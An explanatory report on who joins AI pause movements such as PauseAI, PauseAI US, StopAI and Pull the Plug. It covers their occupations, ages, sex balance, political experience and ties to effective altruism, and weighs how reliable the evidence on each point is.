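# Who joins AI pause movements and why

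## The groups, the degrees of joining, and how we know who joins

The AI pause movement is a loose set of campaign groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, temporarily or permanently. It began in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause. In May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who had put a job on hold because he was worried about AI, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Other groups followed, some more radical and some with quite different concerns. Nearly all the people in these groups are volunteers. The evidence about who they are is partial, and no reliable overall description exists.

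The movement began with worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Campaigners see the main danger in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, and in the more capable systems that might follow. Many of them give a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. Campaigners reprinted the line in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for an American protest that October.

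People were working professionally on the risk of AI catastrophes long before anyone marched about it. Much of the early work was funded and staffed by effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Insiders use "the AI safety community" to mean the researchers, policy staff and funders who now work on preventing AI catastrophes for a living. They have mostly taken jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". The pause groups developed alongside this community, share some of its people, and often quarrel with it.

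### The groups

PauseAI, the best-known group, began as a server on Discord, a chat platform, and is now a federation with national groups in more than fifteen countries. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Chapters run their own work but sign up to common values and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the PauseAI name, as da Rui and Fournes explain in their mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Maxime Fournes has led the organisation since December 2025. PauseAI publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Volunteers hand out flyers, write to and meet politicians, and hold legal, peaceful protests.

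PauseAI US is a legally separate American non-profit led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It builds a grassroots movement and lobbies lawmakers. The relation between the two organisations understandably confuses outsiders, since PauseAI's own website lists Elmore among its national chapter leaders, while da Rui and Fournes call the American group "a distinct entity" with a different approach. A figure for "PauseAI" may therefore include or exclude PauseAI US.

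StopAI wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience to press for it, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, StopAI's founders set it up in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action. PauseAI US says it has never worked with StopAI.

In 2026 other kinds of people became involved, mostly through partner groups. One of these, Pull the Plug, started in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders are Frieda Lurken, who helped set up the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. Its *About Us* calls for binding citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people would decide how the country uses AI, and presents the founders as people worried about their industries, communities and environment.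 The group does not ask for a pause as such, but it marched through London with PauseAI on 28 February 2026.

Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, the American newcomer, in August 2026. Its "Freeze AI" walkout on 20 October took place in 50 US cities and on college campuses, though only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported. Irreplaceable eventually named 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March, Public Citizen, the young climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement, and Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded to organise the public around the risks of AI. PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI are not among the partners.

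Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns PauseAI and its offshoots, which limits any general claim about who joins. Someone who walked out with a nurses' union in October was campaigning for a halt to AI development, and so belongs to the pause movement in the plain sense of the term, but may never have heard of PauseAI. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) described civil society's response to AI as small, concentrated in the Global North, and split between those who fight present harms and those who fear extinction. The coalitions of 2026 have brought some people from both camps to the same protests, but the camps have not yet merged.

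### Supporters, participants and core volunteers

Much of the disagreement about who joins comes from people using "join" to mean different things. A supporter has signed up, followed an account or entered a chat server, but does no regular work. A participant comes to a protest or takes part in another action when asked. A core volunteer gives unpaid hours every month to running the group. The effort involved varies widely. PauseAI has a tool for emailing a politician in under a minute, and it also has a volunteer in Germany who works full time on local groups and travels to new cities to help with their first event.

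Three accounts of the movement differ but could all be true, because they may describe different groups of people. According to PauseAI's FAQ, as quoted by a commenter under Transformer's guide, most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists and many are involved in AI development. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, guessed that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the environment was one of the most salient concerns at the London march. The FAQ probably describes the regulars, the Australian director was talking about new arrivals, and Transformer's reporter met people who had come out for one day, an unknown share of them through Pull the Plug.

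In at least one other movement, the mix of people changed with the degree of commitment. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) studied Extinction Rebellion's mass actions in London in 2019. People aged 56 and over made up 23.1% of participants but 32.2% of those charged with an offence, so a study of defendants alone would have made the movement look older than it was. No comparable data exist for AI pause movements, and there is no reason to assume that the same age pattern would hold. Still, findings about PauseAI's core volunteers may not hold for its marchers, nor findings about marchers for the much larger number of people who only follow it.

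### What each kind of evidence is worth

A good protest survey is the best evidence of who joins. Interviews by journalists come next, then leaders' estimates, then first-person accounts. An organisation's own headcount comes last because it doesn't describe the people counted.

The counts themselves are unreliable. Da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI had no way of tracking participation until its first email campaign with the new tool in 2026, and they give their figures in a fundraising appeal. Turnout figures are also unreliable. For the London march, Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands".

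Leaders' estimates are underrated evidence, because a chapter leader meets far more members than any visiting reporter does and sees who comes back. But neither the FAQ nor the Australian director gives a count to support the estimate, and leaders have an image to protect. Da Rui and Fournes list being taken for Luddites among the main dangers to their movement, so we would expect PauseAI to claim that most members love technology whether or not it is true. The Australian director's guess is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation whose central message is about extinction, but it is still one person's impression of one small chapter.

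Journalists can approach anyone, but they interview few people and choose them themselves. At the London march, the Transformer reporter's interviewees included a musician, a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag, and a graduate in computational intelligence who feared ending up as raw material for an AI that makes paperclips. They may have been typical of the crowd, or the reporter may have been drawn to people who stood out. Transformer also gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work, which may make its writers quicker to recognise some kinds of protester than others. *The science of contemporary street protest* (Fisher, Andrews and colleagues, 2019) reviews research showing that newspapers favour protests that are large and close to their own offices. PauseAI has chapters in Kenya and Nigeria,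 but the interviews come mainly from London and San Francisco.

First-person accounts are the best source for the order of events in one person's life, such as what they read, whom they met and what finally prompted them to attend, but they are poor evidence of how common that experience is. Two of the several hundred people on the London march wrote about it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who expected everyone to die if the AI labs reach superintelligence, but was otherwise optimistic about AI and thought the fuss about water use was dumb. The other account is by the Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who also came as a mother and a creative worker.

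### How a protest survey works

A protest survey is a questionnaire given to a systematic sample of the people at a demonstration. Researchers usually spread out to cover the whole crowd and follow a fixed rule about whom to approach, such as every tenth person along a row. Without such a rule, interviewers tend to approach people who look friendly or carry the best placards.

Saunders and colleagues used a standard version of the method on Extinction Rebellion. Over the two actions, their team held 303 short face-to-face interviews and handed out leaflets with a link to a longer questionnaire, which 232 people completed. People are less likely to refuse a short interview than to ignore a long questionnaire, so comparing the two sets of answers gives an idea of who failed to reply. Earlier press profiles had presented "ordinary" rebels such as retirees, GPs and former police officers. The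 survey only partly supported that picture. Most participants had little experience of protest, but 85% held a degree, more than twice the national average.

Surveying a protest does not require many respondents. At the "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in Washington in October 2025, a team under the sociologist Dana Fisher questioned 348 people sampled at random throughout the crowd, according to CECE's *Environmental Equity, Conflict, & Justice*, a web page of Fisher's research centre at American University. Scientific American's *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, ‘No Kings’ Survey Finds* reported that the crowd may have exceeded 200,000. If everyone approached agrees to answer, a random sample of that size comes within about five percentage points of the truth nineteen times in twenty, and the size of the crowd hardly affects this. At a march of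 300, a hundred questionnaires would give a margin of about eight points. Ten interviews would give a margin of around thirty, even if the ten people were chosen at random.

Interviews with spokespeople cannot make up the difference, because doing more of them does not reduce the error. PauseAI's local groups pass regional media requests to their national teams, and important or national requests go to the communications director, so a reporter who uses official channels meets people the organisation has picked. Training events have a similar problem. PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026 drew around eighty people from fifteen countries, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. A researcher who interviewed all of them would learn a lot about committed volunteers with the time to travel, but almost nothing about people who march only once.

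Protest surveys have limits too, because they miss supporters who never march and volunteers who didn't attend that day. A survey of a joint march describes the coalition as a whole unless it also records which group brought each person.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published survey of PauseAI's members or of the marchers at any AI protest in 2025 or 2026. Cost doesn't really prevent one. CECE sent a team of four to survey a No Kings crowd of around 100,000 in Philadelphia, and its researchers have since found that QR codes and tablets collect answers efficiently in large crowds. A movement can also survey its own members, as Extinction Rebellion does. Its *Movement survey 2026* (2026) got 705 valid responses to the longer questionnaire, although most came from long-term members, as usually happens when people choose whether to answer.

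Existing research on mobilising people about AI concerns the general public. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on the subject. It proposed to test messages on representative samples and to interview 20 to 30 leaders, funders and advocates, but not rank-and-file members. Its trial of March 2026, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. This finding does not describe activists, because a message that fails to move most of the public can still be the one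 that brought in the few hundred people who turn up.

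## Ages, occupations and earlier political experience

Most PauseAI organisers and regular volunteers whose occupations are public are students or have professional jobs, often in computing, and many had never campaigned before they joined. The people who march with them are a more mixed group. Without a membership survey, both statements are based on a few dozen people who are known because they ran a chapter, spoke at a rally, talked to a reporter or wrote about themselves online.

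### Occupations

Some of PauseAI's leading organisers know the technology well. Maxime Fournes worked in deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, for about ten years before becoming a full-time activist. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, studies the inner workings of language models as a doctoral student at Oxford, according to Future Humanism, a website that draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

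Running a chapter does not require such a background. The founders of PauseAI Australia include a maths teacher, who claims "no technical skills and no capital", and someone who works in IT automation. Both described themselves in comments on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal.

The core volunteers come from a wider range of professions, though mostly ones that require a degree. Da Rui and Fournes often hear from volunteers in law and risk management. After PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, some attendees started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore litigation over governments' negligence on AI risk. Another volunteer, who knew about ethical investment, proposed guidelines that account for how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. A software developer quit his job and has volunteered full time since March 2026. *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an October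 2026 feature in Huck magazine, profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who has put her degree on hold. She now writes about AI safety, and she has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest for PauseAI.

Marchers are more varied still. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) describes about twenty people outside a government department in London in May 2024. They included an Oxford undergraduate, a freelance writer who had seen demand for her work fall since ChatGPT came out, and Anthony Bailey, who now leads PauseAI's software team. At the much larger London march of February 2026, Transformer found people from academia, technology and policy, fields whose members have traditionally worried about extinction, alongside the musician and the illustrators. The same year, Will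 Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, spoke at a San Francisco march organised by Stop the AI Race, according to another speaker's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*.

Huck also promises to include scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. But it covers everyone who resists the tech industry's plans for AI, some of whom may have no interest in a pause.

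The table lists people whom these sources name. Reporters chose most of them, so they are not a representative sample. The table omits ages because the coverage seldom gives them. A dash means that the information is missing, and the person may still have been an activist before.

| Person | Part in the movement | Occupation or studies | Earlier activism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxime Fournes | Chief executive, PauseAI | Formerly in deep learning | — | da Rui and Fournes |
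| Joseph Miller | Director, PauseAI UK | Doctoral student, Oxford | — | Future Humanism |
| Frieda Lurken | Co-founder, Pull the Plug | — | Co-founder of Extinction Rebellion | Transformer |
| Harry Atkinson | Co-founder, Pull the Plug | Former story editor in film | — | Transformer |
| Laiba Rehman | Volunteer, PauseAI | Astrophysics student, studies on hold; AI safety writer | — | Huck |
| Gideon Futerman | Speaker, London, May 2024 | Undergraduate, Oxford | — | Gordon |
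| Tara Steele | Protester, London, May 2024 | Freelance writer | — | Gordon |
| Will Fithian | Speaker, San Francisco, 2026 | Professor of statistics, Berkeley | — | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| Rachael Kent | Speaker, London, February 2026 | Lecturer, King's College London | Won a class action against Apple | Transformer |
| Callum Burns-Curd | Marcher, London, February 2026 | Master's degree in computational intelligence | — | Transformer |

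The table includes no van drivers, shop workers or people who look after patients. This may partly reflect whom reporters chose to write about, but Extinction Rebellion's participants were also mostly graduates. The October 2026 walkout may have attracted different people, since a nurses' union was one of its partners, but the list of partners doesn't show who attended.

### Age, sex and country

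Observers agree that the protesters look young. WIRED's reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, described the twenty or so people at the May 2024 protest as a "group of mostly young men". Writing for Extinction Rebellion UK, one of its volunteers credited young people with organising the February 2026 march, and one of the groups behind it was called Mad Youth Organise. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a Spectator column, thought the event ridiculous but noticed the "younger activists", including a student speaker who looked about 19.

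The marchers probably were young, since both a supporter and a mocker described them that way. But Evans remembers the 1970s scare over silicon chips, and might well call a 35-year-old young. There may also have been older marchers whom nobody wrote about, because speakers and organisers are easier to notice than people at the back.

Men appear to be a majority of PauseAI's organisers and, at least in 2024, of its protesters. In early 2026 PauseAI listed 19 people as leadership team members or heads of national chapters. Judging by first names, which are a rough guide, about five of them are women. The list leaves out some prominent people, among them Matilda da Rui, who co-wrote the funding appeal, so the true share of women could be somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to reach half.

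Women were much more visible at the London march in 2026. A woman led the chants, and Kent and Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, gave speeches. Pull the Plug and the other partners brought many of the marchers, so the difference from 2024 may be due more to them than to any change within PauseAI. No one seems to have counted the men and women in either crowd.

The same list names chapter heads in 13 countries, eight of them in Europe. The others are the United States, Canada, Australia, Nigeria and Kenya. The list gives the country where each person organises, not their nationality. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that PauseAI has made contacts in Asia but has no organised presence there. It is easier to hold a protest than to sustain a chapter. Gordon reported protests in Brazil and Norway on the same day in May 2024 as the one in London, but neither country has a chapter head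 on the 2026 list.

### Newcomers and veterans

PauseAI's first volunteers mostly had no experience of organising or advocacy, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI UK says that a large fraction of its members had never taken part in grassroots advocacy. It considers this a strength because newcomers make its protests more interesting to the media and more appealing to people who are not very political. It wants to look like a group of ordinary citizens, so it has a reason to exaggerate how many of its members are new to advocacy.

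Volunteers' stories make the claim of inexperience more believable, because they are rather embarrassing. The IT automation worker in Australia spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician, was "woeful" at the first meeting with a politician's staff, and still feels unsuited to the work in temperament and skill. Da Rui and Fournes recall that some volunteers at PauseAI's first conference, in 2025, felt awkward even talking to their families about AI risk. Volunteers were also trained in how to hand out flyers, which experienced campaigners would not have needed.

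When PauseAI reorganised after December 2025, it deliberately recruited what da Rui and Fournes call "experienced movement builders" as executives and country organisers. Some chapters already had such people. At a meeting of representatives from national chapters, one of the Australians suggested ethical investment guidelines. Within minutes, a representative from another country who had worked in climate advocacy warned that companies could set up sham schemes of their own, and gave examples from greenwashing.

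Experienced activists founded the groups that joined the cause later. Lurken had helped to found a mass movement before Pull the Plug. Irreplaceable's founders also came from other movements, and many of the groups it lists as partners in the October walkout, such as Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen and New York Communities for Change, existed long before the first marches about AI. Organisers like these can call on members who have been on many demonstrations. They also bring habits and grievances from earlier causes, which PauseAI's first volunteers mostly lacked.

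Stop the AI Race is harder to classify. It was a partner in the October walkout, and its organiser Max Blair spoke at the San Francisco rally alongside Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable, according to KQED. But *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that the group's own march earlier in the year drew mainly people who think AI is quite likely to kill everyone. Most of the crowd already knew the subject but had not attended earlier protests such as PauseAI's.

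Some people who are new to protest already take part in politics in other ways. Saunders and colleagues watched 144 court cases that followed Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019, and the defendant had a previous conviction for protest in only two of them. Yet their survey showed that Extinction Rebellion's activists were much more likely than other people to vote and to belong to a political party. PauseAI's newcomers may be similar, or they may never have cared much about politics until they started worrying about AI. PauseAI could find out by including a couple of questions on a membership form.

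Newcomers also gain experience quickly. By October 2019, six months after those arrests, 12.4% of the people at Extinction Rebellion's protests had been arrested at a protest before, and a core of the movement had already been through local meetings and earlier actions. PauseAI has been running since 2023, and its early volunteers have since trained later ones. "Most of our volunteers are new to this" probably described its organisers better in 2023 than it does now, even if it still fits the people who join each month.

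### How activists compare with the public that wants a pause

Far more people favour a pause than protest for one. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to match the US population. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. Support exceeded opposition in every group the researchers looked at and was strongest in the oldest group. Opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women, which works out to about 30% of men and 20% of women if the sexes are equal in number. Support did not vary with political identity.

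The poll is more than three years old, and its question was modelled on the open letter of March 2023, which asked for much less than the binding treaty that PauseAI wants. The finding about age is also less certain than the one about sex, because other online polling has found the most support among the youngest adults. Even so, a random sample of people who supported a pause in 2023 would have had slightly more women than men, many pensioners, and Republicans in proportion to their numbers. The group outside the ministry in London in 2024 had a very different makeup. The American coalition of 2026 may be closer to the sample on age and sex, as its partners include Women's March and the women's rights group UltraViolet, but most of them are on the left.

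Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and in the same survey 72% of adults said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI. Fewer than 10% worried a lot. Activists presumably come from this worried minority, which apparently isn't made up mostly of young men, since Rethink Priorities found relatively little difference between demographic groups in how much people worried. Something other than the amount of worry must therefore affect which worried people become activists.

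The kind of worry people have about AI may help explain who joins. Women in the poll were keener than men on a pause but more sceptical that AI will ever become more intelligent than people. Older adults were much more sceptical of this than younger ones, and the share who thought AI was at all likely to cause extinction fell with age. So the people most in favour of a pause were among the least likely to share the belief that PauseAI grew out of. A retired woman who wants AI to slow down because she distrusts the companies, or fears for her grandchildren's jobs, may have little interest in a group that talks about superintelligence.

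How people find the movement must also affect who joins. PauseAI started on Discord, which first became popular with people who play video games. The software developer who quit his job learned about AGI from podcasts, then watched a YouTube recording of a talk at a PauseAI conference, then joined the Discord server. Someone who doesn't spend hours on podcasts and YouTube would be unlikely to follow that route. In Germany, PauseAI finds some of its local leaders by approaching effective altruism and AI safety groups, which are fairly small and technical.

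Groups that recruit through friends tend to keep the mix of people they started with. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, virtually everyone at the Stop the AI Race march seemed to be there because they knew someone else who was going, despite the work put into flyers. If the first members are mostly young men in technical jobs, many of their friends will be too. If this is right, the movement should come to resemble its sympathisers only when people with different friends start recruiting, which is roughly what unions and women's groups began to do in 2026.

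These explanations are hard to separate. The evidence for the difference in beliefs comes from a large poll, while the evidence for the role of Discord and podcasts comes from a few stories. But the poll measured public opinion and did not track who joined campaign groups, so the link between belief and joining is an inference.

### Spare time

A simpler explanation is that activists are the people who have time. Sociologists call this biographical availability, or freedom from the work and family duties that would stop a person from acting on a belief. Students and many retired people have a lot of it, while a parent with a full-time job has little. The term comes from Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in which volunteers, mostly students, went to Mississippi to help black citizens register to vote.

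Several of the cases fit well. Rehman, Futerman, Miller and the 19-year-old speaker in London were all students of some kind when they became visible in the movement. Students can usually rearrange their weeks, and can interrupt a degree more easily than most people can interrupt a career. Freelance writers like Steele at least control their own hours, and Steele's working hours had become less valuable.

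The idea that spare time decides who joins PauseAI fits retired people badly. They have more free time than almost anyone, and in the 2023 poll the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Yet nobody in the table is described as retired, and observers of AI protests often remark on how young the crowd is. In Extinction Rebellion, by contrast, people aged 56 and over made up nearly a quarter of participants in 2019. Spare time cannot explain this difference between the two movements, because British pensioners had as much of it in 2026 as in 2019.

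For some parents who join, family takes up time but also supplies the reason to act. In the discussion under the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, one of the two described engaged volunteers who fit the work around busy lives because they constantly remember that their children's lives are at stake. Fithian's speech in San Francisco was about his children's future. In Australia, a maths teacher and an IT worker founded a chapter while working.

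The most committed volunteers often become convinced first and free up their time afterwards, the reverse of the order the theory assumes. Fournes spent two years working for PauseAI full time and unpaid, the software developer gave up a job, and Rehman paused her degree. Their availability was largely a result of joining. Having little to lose still helps. The developer thought he was unlikely to get a high-paying job because AI was already replacing people in his profession, so he gave up less by quitting than he would have a few years earlier. Working unpaid for two years also requires savings or another income, and people who have neither may care just as much but never appear on any list of organisers.

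McAdam's own results suggest that availability explains only part of who took part in Freedom Summer. Everyone who applied believed in the project, and most were students with a summer free. According to da Rui and Fournes, the applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising. Spare time could therefore explain more about who applied than about who went. Most of PauseAI's first volunteers lacked the organising experience that mattered in Mississippi. This is not very surprising, because writing to a politician is legal and safe, even for a beginner who does it badly.

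Free time seems to have more effect on how much people do than on whether they join, and chapters have arranged their work around this. PauseAI UK built an online platform where volunteers can choose tasks that suit their skills, location and free hours. In Australia, experienced volunteers will meet a politician on behalf of someone who doesn't feel up to it. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter, was offered a meeting, and asked one of the chapter's founders to go instead. Small groups still rely heavily on a few people with time to spare. Some of PauseAI's early groups folded when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away.

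## Ties to effective altruism, AI safety research and the tech industry

Some of the pause movement's first organisers came from effective altruism and AI safety research, as did much of its thinking about extinction and part of its money. Yet most people in those communities never joined, and the head of PauseAI US has publicly broken with effective altruism. In the tech industry, too, far more people have signed statements about the danger than have become activists.

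### Holly Elmore's break with EA

Elmore's route from EA into the movement is the best documented. Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and then studied wild animal welfare at a think tank. The think tank was Rethink Priorities, which also ran the April 2023 poll on a pause. She also organised for EA at Harvard and considers herself to have been an EA leader for a decade.

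She heard about AI risk throughout those years but did not work on it, as she said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. In 2026 she told the podcast host Liron Shapira what had changed, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Early on, she had asked why nobody talked to the public about the danger. People told her that the subject was too weird, that looking weird would hurt the community, and that it was better to find a technical fix. Then ChatGPT convinced her that the problem was urgent, and the open letter of March 2023 and the polls around it convinced her that the public would listen. Effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community that formed around the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, still showed no enthusiasm for talking to the public, so she quit her job and did it herself.

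Elmore's break with EA took about three years. *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began in 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, records most of it. In December of that year, after a fraud scandal involving the major EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, she begged other members not to tear EA down. In February 2024 she still called herself an EA but insisted that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need EA's approval. By June 2025 she was accusing the community of a "serious courage problem" and comparing herself to a spurned lover. Around the end of 2025, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she addressed its members as people she had left and wrote that EA was now about working at an AI lab "or wishing you could work at an AI lab".

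Elmore criticizes EA for abandoning its principles, not for the principles themselves. She praises the EA she first joined for its field trials, pledge drives and willingness to do unglamorous work, and she sees the same spirit in PauseAI's volunteers. She has since moved from San Francisco to Washington because PauseAI US now focuses on getting constituents to talk to their representatives.

### Ties among other organisers

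Other organisers have backgrounds similar to Elmore's. Felix De Simone, who runs organising for PauseAI US, was a leader of the EA group at the University of Chicago and worked on climate campaigns. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is an AI safety researcher, and PauseAI Germany recruits some of its local leaders from EA and AI safety groups. But Meindertsma and Fournes came from business and the tech industry.

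The groups also still ask these communities for money. *One year of PauseAI UK*, posted on the EA Forum, warned in 2026 that the British group had no funding beyond June. Da Rui and Fournes addressed their appeal to "the existential AI safety community". According to Goldman, PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter.

Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary volunteers come from EA. Someone who had met people at PauseAI commented on Elmore's farewell post that the two groups share members, donors and beliefs, but gave no numbers. The known ties are mostly among organisers, whose careers are easier to look up than volunteers'.

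### Why most of EA stayed away

Many people in EA and AI safety prefer to influence AI companies and governments from the inside. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to delay and weaken the Act. De Simone told Transformer that the climate movement learned long ago from companies like Exxon not to trust an industry to shape the public debate. Elmore told Shapira that safety researchers now either work for AI companies or depend on them for access to the models.

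Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, supported part of Elmore's argument in a reply to her. He wrote that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect even people who think they are immune, and that he had struggled with this himself. His testimony is good evidence that working inside a lab changes people, but it doesn't show that protesting outside one achieves more.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Another reply to Elmore quoted the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued soon after Biden's order that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up a chance better saved for when the systems were more dangerous. He preferred to put the political effort into alignment research and helping governments supervise the companies. But he said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, which is roughly what PauseAI wants. Elmore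 says Shulman later told her that he had meant only that unilateral pauses would be bad. His argument for waiting is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI has become far more capable and the more dangerous stage he wanted to wait for is much closer.

Fear of losing credibility is probably a bigger obstacle. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who largely agreed with Elmore, wrote that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer, warned that a popular movement would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

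In April 2026, a young man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters then learned that he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said that he was never a member and that none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore, who was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, told Goldman that the questions about him began as soon as she landed.

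Activists answer that a movement needs both insiders and protesters. Da Rui and Fournes take this idea from the strategist Bill Moyer, and argue that policy experts can make the case to politicians while PauseAI shows that voters care. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical fringe can help a whole cause or hurt it, particularly if people turn violent. Her group credits Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks with making home insulation a prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups. Policy experts therefore have good reason to keep some distance from protesters, but not necessarily to oppose them.

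Others doubt that protest will work. Da Rui and Fournes report a common view that public opinion has little effect on a decision like this, and that nobody could build a large enough movement in time. They reply that organised voters would help any serious safety law, even if a pause never comes. They also cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support. This is thin evidence, because politicians may also ask for more public support as a polite way to avoid acting.

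Elmore considers the doubt circular, because EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the whole approach. She is right that turnout can't be a fair test if the people judging it are the ones who didn't come. But it was also fair for a sympathetic reader to ask what PauseAI's advocacy had achieved and what it had cost.

Many people in these communities also dislike protesting itself. In a podcast quoted by Transformer, Elmore said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Both EAs and rationalists value careful, hedged statements, which are hard to fit on a placard. Elmore wrote in June 2022 that both groups were anxious about politics because success there requires motivated reasoning, meaning arguing towards a conclusion one has already chosen.

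A dispute in February 2024 shows what protesting can be like for someone from this culture. Elmore's press release for a protest at OpenAI said the company had changed its charter, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected the mistake and told the protesters, but Mikhail Samin, who had attended, still published a complaint. He argued that even the final wording led people to think OpenAI was working on military AI, when it was helping the Pentagon with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing veteran suicide prevention. He wanted the EA community to find a way to prevent such mistakes. Elmore refused any such oversight, and spent part of what should have been a celebration crying in the bathroom.

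Samin's concern for accuracy was reasonable, especially because campaigners ask politicians to trust what they say about AI. But few volunteers would want to organise a protest if they expected this sort of review afterwards. Elmore now believes that demands for rigour help EAs avoid asking whether a pause is right.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, raised a related worry, telling Transformer that a broad alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He gave the water used by data centres as an example. Rogers thinks insiders underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. Meeting the activists can ease such worries. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a visitor to a PauseAI conference who made signs, trained to lobby and joined a protest, and was surprised by how reasonable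 the group's strategy seemed. However, someone willing to spend days at such a conference was probably fairly open to persuasion.

EAs as a whole do not necessarily oppose the movement. One participant in Elmore's thread guessed that most EAs and rationalists would not support a pause, but would also dislike the labs' racing and their resistance to regulation. Another pointed out that PauseAI US had ranked very well in an EA Forum vote on how to share out donations, and that many of Elmore's posts were popular there. Elmore's explanation is that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, while people in influential jobs around San Francisco do not. If she is right, the movement recruits mainly from the edges of EA, among people who risk offending fewer colleagues. PauseAI would have suited many of the enthusiasts EA had in 2019. A long-standing member recalled in the same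 discussion that they had time and energy, but that EA struggled to find them anything to do.

### Whom Elmore's attacks attract and repel

Elmore's criticism of individuals has probably affected who joins, though the overall direction is hard to judge. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher formerly at Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore called him a sellout. The interviewer in Foom magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but found that Elmore's bluntness helped clarify the question.

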